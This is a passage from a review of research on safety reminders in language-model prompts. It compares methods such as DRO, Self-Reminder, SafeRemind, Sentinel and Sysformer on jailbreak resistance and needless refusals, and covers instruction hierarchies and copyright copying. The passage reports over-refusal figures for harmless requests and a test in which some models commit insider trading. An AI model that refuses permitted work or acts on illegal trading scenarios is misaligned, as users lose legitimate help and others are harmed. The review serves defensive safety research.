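| An open harmful request | 8 | 10 | 11 |

The ordinary prompt adds 2 to every score, so the model refuses the harmless question about the frozen process as well as the disguised harmful request. A better prompt would have to lower the score of the harmless question and raise the score of the harmful one.

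Chujie Zheng and colleagues tried to produce such a prompt with a method they call Directed Representation Optimization (DRO). *The Safety Operator* (2026), which proposes a rival method, explains how DRO works in detail:

1. Convert a written safety prompt into the numbers the model uses to represent its words. Unlike words, these numbers can change in very small steps.
2. Record the activations for harmful and harmless queries with and without the prompt, and find the four directions in which they vary most.
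3. Within those four dimensions, identify the direction associated with refusal.
4. Adjust the prompt's numbers so that harmful queries move along that direction and harmless ones move the opposite way. The model itself does not change.

Chujie Zheng and colleagues tested DRO on eight models, with jailbreaks and with types of request they had not used for tuning. They report that DRO made human-written safety prompts much more effective without reducing general performance. But the tuned prompt is a set of numbers, so a developer who can only send text to a model can't use it.

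*The Safety Operator* objects that DRO moves harmless queries away from where the original prompt put them but doesn't guarantee that they return to where they would be without a prompt. So a harmless query could fall below the refusal threshold and still get a different answer from the one the unprompted model would give.

Researchers added safety prompts and measured the change in activations, which is direct evidence that the prompts move them. The evidence that this movement causes the extra refusals is less direct. DRO's tuned prompt changes both the activations and the replies, but it may also affect the model in other ways.

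### From detecting harm to refusing

*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) investigates how a model gets from detecting harm to refusing. Each layer of a model has two main parts, and each part adds an update to the activations. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's activations separately. Weng and colleagues propose that attention mainly supplies the information that a request is harmful, and that the MLPs turn this information into a refusal.

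They first measured both steps in 18 pairs of models, each with a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. To measure detection, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the updates from one part of the model. To measure refusal, they calculated how much each update favoured words such as "Sorry" and "cannot" over words such as "Sure" and "Here".

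The classifier detected harmful requests better from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models. In all 18 instruction-trained models, the MLP updates did more than the attention updates to favour refusal words specifically for harmful requests. This MLP effect was stronger in every instruction-trained model than in its base version, but training did not consistently make harm easier to detect. So base models already seem to contain the information that a request is harmful, and later training mainly makes them respond to it by refusing. These results are correlational, though, and a classifier can find information that the model never uses.

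Weng and colleagues then took the attention updates from a harmful request and inserted them while the model processed a similarly worded harmless one. In another condition, they also restored the original MLP updates in some later layers. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused when it answered without reasoning first.

| Model | No intervention | Attention updates replaced | Attention replaced, MLP updates restored |
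|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

The first three models fit the proposed pathway well. Information from attention caused needless refusals, and most of these refusals disappeared when the later MLPs didn't respond to it. As a check, the researchers restored attention updates in the same later layers, which removed far less of the push towards refusal words than restoring the MLP updates did.

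The intervention did not increase refusals in Qwen3.5-9B. It added only two refusals in Qwen3-8B and one in Gemma-4-12B when those models reasoned before answering. The causal evidence is therefore good for three models in one mode, but it doesn't establish a general mechanism. None of these experiments included a reminder, so they show how a request can lead to refusal but not which step a reminder affects.

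### A helpfulness reminder as a control

In a separate test, Weng and colleagues measured how reminders affected the replies of eight open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They placed a safety reminder, a helpfulness reminder or both after the user's request, and also tested Self-Reminder. They used GPT-5.6-luna to judge the replies. The rates below are averages across the models.

| Added text | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | Sensitive harmless requests refused | Ordinary requests refused |
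|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.97% | 88.73% | 0.00% |
| Helpfulness reminder | 68.22% | 59.95% | 0.00% |
| Combined reminder | 45.73% | 76.70% | 0.13% |
| Self-Reminder | 41.03% | 83.64% | 0.13% |
| Safety reminder | 30.45% | 85.24% | 2.90% |
| Reminder chosen for each request | 35.17% | 55.72% | 0.13% |

The starting rates are so high because the researchers chose prompts that the models had already handled badly. All 671 jailbreak prompts had succeeded against the model being tested, and it had refused all 694 sensitive but harmless requests. The table therefore doesn't show how often these models fail in general.

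Self-Reminder reduced successful jailbreaks by 54.9 percentage points, and the safety reminder reduced them by 65.5. The helpfulness reminder encouraged the model to help, yet it also reduced them by 27.8 points, about half of Self-Reminder's effect and 42% of the safety reminder's. Xie and colleagues' experiment had no control sentence, so part of its 48-point fall may also have come from something other than the safety content.

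Adding text to a jailbreak prompt may weaken it, whatever the text says. Some of these prompts came from automated searches for wording that defeats a model, and such wording can stop working when other text follows it. The test also included only jailbreak prompts that had previously worked, so it couldn't detect cases where the extra text made a jailbreak succeed. If any added sentence changes some replies more or less at random, nearly all of those changes will count as improvements when almost all the starting replies were failures.

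The refusal rate for harmless requests suggests that this did happen. It fell from 88.73% to 85.24%, although the safety reminder should have raised it.

However, the helpfulness reminder is not a neutral control, because it pushes the model in the opposite direction from the safety reminder. The jailbreak success rate was 37.8 points lower with the safety reminder than with the helpfulness reminder. If encouragement to help makes some jailbreaks more likely to succeed, the success rate would have been lower with a neutral sentence than with the helpfulness reminder, and the safety content would account for less than 37.8 points. The paper doesn't give the wording of the helpfulness reminder, which might also have mentioned safety.

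The safety reminder also made models refuse an average of 2.9% of ordinary requests they had previously answered. The average was 6.95% for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which implies about 0.5% for the other five models. Self-Reminder caused almost no such refusals.

### Choosing a reminder for each request

The last row of the table shows Sentinel, a method by Weng and colleagues that gives different requests different reminders. After the model has processed a request but before it starts to reply, a classifier uses the model's attention and MLP activations to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it. Depending on the prediction, Sentinel adds the safety reminder, the helpfulness reminder, both or neither.

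Jailbreaks succeeded 4.7 percentage points more often with Sentinel than when the safety reminder was always used, but refusals of sensitive harmless requests fell by 29.5 points. A fixed reminder can't reduce both jailbreaks and needless refusals well, because they require opposite corrections. A filter has a similar limitation, because it can block replies but can't undo the model's own refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, cut the jailbreak success rate to 26.58%, but 92.53% of the sensitive harmless requests ended in refusal.

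Both signals contributed to the result. The refusal rate for sensitive but harmless requests was 74.32% with only the attention signals and 67.47% with only the MLP signals. The detail in the signals also mattered, since reducing them to one average for attention and one for the MLPs raised the jailbreak success rate to 50.01% and the refusal rate for those harmless requests to 67.89%.

Weng and colleagues put all versions of a request in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier couldn't succeed by memorising requests. But it was tested on the same kinds of jailbreak it was trained on, and new kinds might produce different signals. The researchers also didn't compare it with a classifier that reads only the text of the request. The results support choosing reminders case by case, but they don't show that a developer needs access to activations to do so.

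### Recognising a risk without refusing

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to notice harm. In six such models, Weng and colleagues could detect harmfulness in the activations throughout the reasoning, but the push towards refusal words became strong only just before the visible answer. This timing may partly reflect how they measured that push. All the word lists they tried contained only words that typically open a reply, so they might have missed a decision to refuse that the model expressed differently during its reasoning.

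In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined the reasoning of three sizes of Qwen3. They used Self-Reminder with almost its original wording, then tried to strengthen its effect. They calculated the average change in activations that the reminder caused across 1,000 harmful instructions, and added a fraction of that change again while the model was answering.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B fulfilled. The last two tests consist of jailbreaks and similar attacks.

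| Test | No reminder | Reminder | Reminder and added activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 38.0% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| SORRY-Bench | 45.9% | 18.2% | 13.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 33.1% | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| FORTRESS | 47.2% | 14.4% | 11.2% |

The reminder alone was very effective, including on the plain harmful requests in the first two tests. Self-Reminder had made almost no difference on average to how older, smaller models that didn't reason first handled plain requests. The reminder alone also didn't harm Qwen3-14B's mathematics. The model scored 92.8% on a set of 500 problems without the reminder and 94.2% with it.

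To find out why some harmful replies remained, Zheng, Xu and colleagues searched the model's reasoning for words such as "harmful" and "illegal", which they took as signs that it had recognised a risk. With the reminder, such words appeared in nearly all of the reasoning about harmful requests, but the model refused a smaller share of those requests. In one example, a user asked for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia and other disorders. The model reasoned that it should not spread harmful or misleading information and looked for a compromise, but then wrote the promotion.

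The word search probably exaggerates this gap because its list of warning words includes "harmful" and "misleading", which both appear in the reminder. A model that merely repeated the reminder would count as having recognised a risk. The essential-oil example shows that the gap exists, but the word counts are poor evidence of its size.

Adding the activations on top of the reminder reduced harmful replies further in all four tests, which suggests that the internal change the reminder causes contributes to refusals. But the researchers never added the activations without the reminder, so they didn't show that the internal change could replace the sentence. They also didn't try a random change of the same size. On XSTest, a score that combines missed refusals with needless ones improved from 0.871 to 0.931 with the reminder, then fell to 0.910 with the added activations. The activations may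 have caused enough additional needless refusals to outweigh their benefit.

### Inserting a reminder into the reasoning

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, put the reminder in the middle of the model's reasoning. They began with a small correlational study in which DeepSeek-R1 7B answered 100 harmful requests and GPT-4.1 labelled each paragraph of its reasoning. Of the 87 usable replies, 49 were safe and 38 were unsafe.

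In the reasoning behind safe replies, 15% of paragraphs (69 of 456) questioned whether the request was acceptable, compared with 4% (23 of 523) for unsafe replies. Kim and colleagues call such questioning nearly absent from unsafe replies, although those 23 paragraphs came from only 38 replies. The difference doesn't show that questioning makes a reply safe, because an obviously harmful request could lead to both more questioning and more refusals.

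SafeRemind tests the idea by intervening in the model's reasoning. At the end of each paragraph of reasoning, it measures how certain the model is about the next token. If the model is certain enough, SafeRemind inserts a passage that begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?", at most once per reply. It uses this timing because the model tended to be more certain just before it questioned a request on its own, though the correlation was modest (p = 0.032).

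Besides a question, the passage contains a list of 14 kinds of content, including violent crime and intellectual property infringement. It also includes an instruction not to respond to requests involving them and a warning that a disclaimer may not be enough. The judge, LlamaGuard3, also uses 14 categories of harm, so the passage may match the judge's standards unusually well.

SafeRemind reduced harmful replies to HarmBench requests in all five models tested:

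| Model | Harmful replies without SafeRemind | Harmful replies with SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.5% | 1.5% |
| AM-Thinking-v1 32B | 21.5% | 15.5% |

The researchers also compared reminder positions in DeepSeek-R1 7B, using 100 harmful requests, the safe requests from XSTest and the 500 mathematics problems.

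| Position of reminder | Harmful replies | Safe requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 14% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the reasoning | 0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
| In the answer | 1% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the reasoning when the model is certain (SafeRemind) | 10% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

Placing the reminder in the reasoning prevented more harmful replies than placing it in the prompt, and reduced mathematics performance less. This comparison tests placement more directly than the tests on agents do, but it may favour the reasoning position. The researchers wrote the reminder to imitate DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, so "Wait" fits naturally there and might read oddly in a prompt.

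The reminder's wording mattered as well as its position. When the model wrote its own reminder for each request, 32% of replies were still harmful, compared with 10% with the fixed passage. Kim and colleagues found that the model's own reminders were often vague, apparently because the harmful request influenced them.

SafeRemind, which inserts reminders into the model's reasoning, still raised the model's refusals of safe requests from 11 to 48 out of 250 (4.4% to 19.2%). On XSTest's unsafe requests, replies containing typical refusal phrases rose from 33.5% to 64.5%. These rates give a d′, which measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, of about 1.3 without SafeRemind and 1.2 with it. The reminders therefore seem mainly to have made this model more likely to refuse requests in general. Allowing up to four insertions instead of one cut harmful replies from 10% to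 3% but raised refusals of safe requests from 19.2% to 24.4%.

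## Why does the same sentence help one model or task and not another?

How often a model complies with harmful requests without a reminder explains much, but not all, of the variation, because a reminder can prevent only the harmful replies the model would otherwise give. Safety training and training to obey system prompts probably matter too, but the main experiments on reminders did not vary either one on its own. Instructions not to copy are also harder to follow because a user's request often gives no sign that the reply will reproduce a copyrighted work.

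### Earlier safety training

An appeal such as "be responsible" gives a model no new information about which replies are harmful, so it may work only by prompting the model to apply standards it learned in safety training. If so, a model with thorough safety training should benefit more from a reminder than a similar model with little. Results for ChatGPT and Vicuna fit this prediction. Self-Reminder removed 71% of ChatGPT's harmful replies but only a fifth of those from Vicuna, whose developers put little emphasis on safety.

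But the two models differ in many other ways, and Vicuna may be worse at following instructions of any kind. Mistral's small 2023 model is a clear counterexample, since it fully answered most of Röttger and colleagues' unsafe requests without a safety prompt and very few with one. So a safety prompt can work very well on a model that rarely refuses by itself. Weng and colleagues found that even base models contain information about whether a request is harmful, which suggests that the prompt may supply the instruction to act on that information.

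Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Sysformer*, gave five small models the same system prompt, which asked for answers that were as helpful as possible "while being safe". Two Llama models refused all 30 harmful requests in one test, while Phi-3.5-mini refused three. The researchers attribute such differences to safety training, but they infer from Phi's low refusal rate that it lacks this training, so the argument is circular. They also didn't test the models without the safety instruction, so their results can't show what effect it had.

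A better test would give the same reminder to one model before and after safety training. The training would have to leave general instruction-following unchanged, or the comparison would have the same flaw as the one between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

### Room to improve

A reminder can't prevent harmful replies that a model wouldn't have given anyway. The fall in percentage points also tends to be small when a model fulfils nearly every harmful request. Suppose a reminder always divides the odds of harmful compliance by five:

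| Harmful compliance without reminder | With reminder | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 15.2 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 64.3% | 25.7 |
| 98% | 90.7% | 7.3 |

The reminder is equally strong in every row, but the fall ranges from less than 2 points to more than 33.

In Xie and colleagues' results, the starting rate of harmful compliance explains most of the gap between Self-Reminder's effect on ChatGPT and its effect on the two safer models, GPT-4 and Llama-2. If Self-Reminder had reduced every model's odds of harmful compliance by the same factor as ChatGPT's, the rate would have fallen by 17 percentage points in GPT-4 and 12 in Llama-2. It actually fell by 15 and 9. Vicuna's rate would have fallen by 43 points but fell by only 17, so something else must have limited the effect on that model.

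Phi-3.5-mini doesn't fit either, since Self-Reminder didn't make it safer on plain harmful requests although it had plenty of room to improve.

Self-Reminder also had little effect on the 17 robot controllers in Nakao and Takemoto's test, which had an average violation rate of 90% without it. A model with such a high rate may lack the behaviour that the reminder is supposed to bring out. But a starting rate can also be high because of the prompts used. Weng and colleagues chose jailbreak prompts that already worked, and Self-Reminder still cut the high starting rate by more than half.

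A developer can investigate the cause by sending the same harmful requests without the jailbreak. If the model refuses them, it already has a standard for refusing such requests, and a reminder may help restore that standard under the jailbreak. If the model fulfils them even without the jailbreak, a rule that specifies what to refuse is more promising than a general appeal to responsibility.

### Training to obey system prompts

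A reminder in the system prompt might also fail because the model gives no special weight to system prompts. If so, models trained to rank the developer's instructions above the user's should respond better to reminders.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, describe how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow such a ranking. System messages came first, then user messages, then text from tools such as web search. The training used two kinds of example:

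- **Compatible instructions.** The researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread these across the system and user messages. They trained the model to answer as though it had received the whole request in one place.
- **Conflicting instructions.** They trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it had no way to proceed.

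The new model resisted attacks better than a version trained without these examples in all the main tests, by up to 63%. An easier method was to add a system message that explained the ranking, which gives the system prompt priority, and told the model to ignore attempts to override it. This worked far less well than the training, although combining the two was sometimes best.

The trained model also resisted jailbreaks over 30% better, though it wasn't trained on any. But the researchers put those jailbreaks in the system message, so ranking that message above the user's can't explain the improvement. The model also became worse at answering harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, so some of the gain may have come from refusing anything that resembles an attack more readily.

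Models differed widely in later tests. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in the data format JSON or in plain prose. Each model followed at least 94% of the instructions when nothing conflicted with them. When the system prompt and the user disagreed, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

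Both instructions were also tested in the user's message to see whether the system role itself mattered. Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 points more often when it was in the system prompt than when it came first in the user's message, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often in the system prompt. Some models barely have a system role. Gemma-3-27B's software adds the system prompt to the user's message, and moving the instruction made almost no difference.

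*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found a similar contrast between model families. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow a ranking of instructions, and when these models chose one of the conflicting options, they usually followed the policy in the system role. Every Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 model usually followed the later, conflicting instruction. This fits the idea that training to obey system prompts matters, although the families' training also differs in other ways.

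However, obedience in these conflicts doesn't reliably predict how a model responds to a safety reminder. Llama-3.1-8B was the least obedient model in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' test, but it improved the most under Self-Reminder in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*. This is probably because a model's training already favours the behaviour in a safety reminder, so following the reminder takes less obedience than following an arbitrary formatting rule. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that their results may not carry over to safety because they tested only rules about format, wording and style.

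### Too many rules and long conversations

Even without a conflict, a model may fail to apply a rule because the system prompt contains many others. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a text adventure game with between one and 20 rules added to the system prompt. Each rule required the model to write particular text under a particular condition. The models followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. The test included no attacks, conflicts or long conversations.

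Some of this decline may be arithmetic. If a test requires a model to apply 20 rules correctly, and it gets each one right 90% of the time, it passes only 12% of the tests. A model can therefore fail most tests while following most of the rules. But a developer who adds a reminder to a prompt with many rules can't assume that it will work as well as it did alone. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged 5.1 rules.

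Long conversations also make models less likely to follow a system prompt. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* tested whether a model still followed its system prompt in conversations filled with 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. The model did worse as the number of examples increased when they were spread over several turns, but not when they were all in one message.

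*IHEval* (2025) found that conflict with earlier conversation lowered models' scores for following formatting rules much more than adding one earlier turn did. Models scored 85.9 when the rules were beside the user's request and 83.5 when they were in the system message. Adding an earlier turn lowered the score to 79.6, and it fell further to 68.9 and then 59.5 as more of the earlier conversation conflicted with the rules. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports that separating system and user messages does not reliably establish which instructions take priority, even for simple formatting rules.

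Training can reduce these failures. Mu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B further on realistic system prompts, with examples of both good and bad replies. Its pass rate rose from 47.3% to 66.9% on their handwritten tests and from 61.9% to 81.0% on the tests with unrelated examples. Its helpfulness score on harmless requests also rose, from 70.4% to 84.4%, in a related test of rule-following. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, passed 83.3% of the handwritten tests, compared with 65.3% for GPT-4o. All these models are now old, so newer ones may handle long prompts much better.

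### Position

Most comparisons of system prompts with user messages change several things at once, because a system prompt comes first, has its own role and usually reads like a policy. Laddha and colleagues kept each instruction's text fixed and changed these features separately. They tested 14 open models on 1,080 scenarios, mostly about which tool to use first, where to save a file, how to format the output, or what order to run three steps in. Code scored the replies, so the results don't depend on a judge model.

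When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. The best place for a rule therefore depends on whether the conflicting text is in the same message.

This may help explain why the first half of Self-Reminder worked better in ChatGPT than the second half, if the reminder and the user's query reached the model as one message. But the comparison is loose, because ChatGPT was a different model and a jailbreak prompt is much longer and more elaborate than one conflicting line about formatting.

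In the tasks about tools and files, all the models followed a policy less often when it came first in the system role than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The researchers changed only the role, so this is strong evidence about these models, but it doesn't show that the role would affect a safety reminder equally.

The researchers searched the replies for key phrases and found that at most 2.9% of replies to a two-way conflict between instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. Developers therefore have to test whether a model ignores a rule, because its replies will seldom mention a conflicting instruction.

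### Length and wording

A long system prompt can still help. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unintended behaviours that models learn from their training data, tested Claude models with the long system prompts that Anthropic publishes. The prompts greatly reduced these behaviours but did not eliminate them. The detailed instructions may have opposed the behaviours directly, or the extra text may have suppressed them regardless of what it said. Telling which would require a control prompt of similar length.

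The wording of a request can matter as much as the wording of a reminder. Aithos' self-published report *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes tests of a well-known scenario in which a model can commit insider trading. The "safety prompts" in the title are test scenarios, not reminders. The researchers wrote 200 versions of the scenario with the same meaning, from much shorter to much longer than the original, and ran each one 100 times per model.

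Claude Sonnet 4 never committed insider trading. Qwen 3 did so in about 31% of runs with the original wording but almost never with much shorter or longer versions. Llama 3.3 did so in more than 85% of runs with the original wording but almost never with much shorter versions. The report gives conflicting results for Llama 3.3 with much longer versions.

Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 had seen the published scenario in training and became vulnerable to its specific wording. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not check the training data or train a model with and without the scenario. Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen the scenario in training, also did worse on the original wording and on versions of similar length, so the original may just be an unusually effective test.

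A reminder could prevent many violations in Llama 3.3 with its original wording, but almost none with a much shorter version. Whatever the cause, a researcher who tried only the shorter version might wrongly conclude that the reminder doesn't work.

### Finding which sentences matter

To find out which safety sentences in a system prompt help, a developer can use the leave-one-out method, which removes one sentence at a time and measures what changes. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith (2026), in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, apply this method without having the model write any replies. They prepare one safe and one unsafe reply to a request, then calculate how likely the model is to produce each. The safety margin, M, is the average log-probability per token of the safe reply minus that of the unsafe one. A positive margin means the model favours the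 safe reply.

The effect of removing a sentence s from a prompt x is:

ΔM = M(x without s) − M(x)

A negative value means that the sentence was making the prompt safer. These invented figures show how the method works:

| Prompt | M | ΔM |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.5 | – |
| Without "Never reveal personal data" | −0.7 | −1.2 |
| Without "This is urgent, so answer at once" | 1.3 | +0.8 |
| Without "Use British spelling" | 0.5 | 0 |

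The developer should keep the privacy rule and consider deleting the line about urgency. The spelling rule makes no difference to safety.

Removing a sentence from a prompt can hide its value if another sentence has the same effect, so Tang and colleagues also add each sentence alone to a minimal prompt. In their privacy example, a line about handling conflicts helped slightly in the full prompt but reduced the margin when used alone. A sentence's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt, which is another reason a reminder might work in one product and fail in another.

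The evidence for the method is preliminary. Tang and colleagues tested five situations on one model with about a billion parameters. The margin compares only two prepared replies, so a model might assign a higher probability to the safe one and still write a different unsafe reply. They report that editing the privacy prompt raised its margin by 14.41. As an average per token, that would multiply the odds in favour of the safe reply by nearly two million for every token, which is hard to believe. The direction of the change is more credible than its size. The method also doesn't measure usefulness, so following it could mean deleting a sentence that the product needs.

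### Adapting the prompt to each request

Like Directed Representation Optimization, Sysformer adjusts the numbers that represent the system prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. But Sysformer makes a new adjustment for every request, using a small added network that reads the user's message first. Sharma and colleagues trained this network to make the model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, with an optional penalty for moving too far from the original prompt.

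The table compares Sysformer with the fixed sentence about being safe, on 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful refused, fixed sentence → Sysformer | Harmless refused, fixed sentence → Sysformer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 90% | 70% → 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 97% | 30% → 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 83% → 100% | 13% → 10% |
| Zephyr-7B | 33% → 93% | 7% → 17% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10% → 90% | 3% → 20% |

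With the fixed sentence, Llama-2 refused far too many harmless requests and Phi fulfilled most harmful ones. Sysformer corrected each model's main fault. A sentence that pushed both models towards refusal would help Phi but make Llama-2 even less useful.

Using one tuned set of numbers for every request raised Phi's refusals of harmful requests only from 10% to 17%, a much smaller gain than Sysformer's. Adapting to each request probably helped Sysformer, but it also had more adjustable numbers, which could account for some of its advantage.

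Sysformer improved resistance to jailbreaks only after its training included six kinds of jailbreak. Four models still refused an average of just 48% to 73% of harmful requests across 22 kinds of jailbreak that were not in the training. Developers who can only send text to a model can't use Sysformer or Directed Representation Optimization. The models tested had no more than eight billion parameters.

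### Why memorised text is different

Many harmful requests are recognisable from their wording. A model can identify a request for a blackmail letter before it starts to reply, and a reminder can prompt it to refuse. A request to continue a paragraph or write a tutorial may contain no sign that the reply could infringe copyright. To avoid copying, the model has to recognise that the words it is about to write come from a protected work.

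Recognising infringing text during generation is difficult because a model writes one token at a time, and no single token is protected by copyright. Copying becomes apparent only over a longer run of words. A model often assigns a very high probability to the next word in a memorised passage, but it does the same in a proverb or a standard legal phrase, so a high probability alone doesn't reveal copying. Infringement also depends on whether the copyright has expired, which the wording of a passage doesn't show.

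The results for Tulu3-8B fit this explanation. An ordinary prompt not to copy reduced the model's recall of poems and book openings more than its copying of web text. The prompt seems to have worked better on the poems and books because users had asked for them by name, so the model could recognise from the request that it would be reproducing an existing work. Some of the copying in these cases was legitimate, however.

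CopyBench (Chen et al.) speculates that its reminder had a weak effect because instruction training doesn't teach a model to tell whether its output comes from copyright-protected material. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the reminder may have had some effect on the one instruction-trained model that received it.

Chat training greatly reduced copying in Meta's Llama models, but that doesn't refute the conjecture, because the training could have taught them to avoid continuing book passages in general without teaching them to recognise protected text. Chen and colleagues couldn't determine how the training reduced copying because Meta's training data is not public. Chat training reduced copying less in models trained on open data.

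An experiment could test the conjecture in three steps:

1. Find passages that a model reproduces from memory, and match them with new passages in a similar style. Ask the model which ones come from existing works, to measure how well it recognises memorised text.
2. Train one copy of the model to make this distinction. Give a second copy the same amount of training on an unrelated task, such as identifying the mood of a passage. Neither copy should receive any training in how to avoid copying.
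3. Test both copies on different books, with and without a reminder not to copy.

If the conjecture is correct, the reminder should reduce copying more in the first copy of the model. If that copy recognises memorised passages well but still reproduces them despite the reminder, the problem is that it fails to act on what it recognises. The training in *ParaPO* can't show whether recognition or obedience matters, because it rewarded the model for paraphrasing when told not to copy, which could have improved either or both.

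The experiment could also have the model write a draft and then check it for copied text, since a finished passage may be easier to recognise than one still in progress. However, checking may not help. When Mu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B review its replies against the system prompt, its pass rate rose from 47.3% to 51.5% on their handwritten tests but fell from 54.9% to 50.5% on another test of rule-following.
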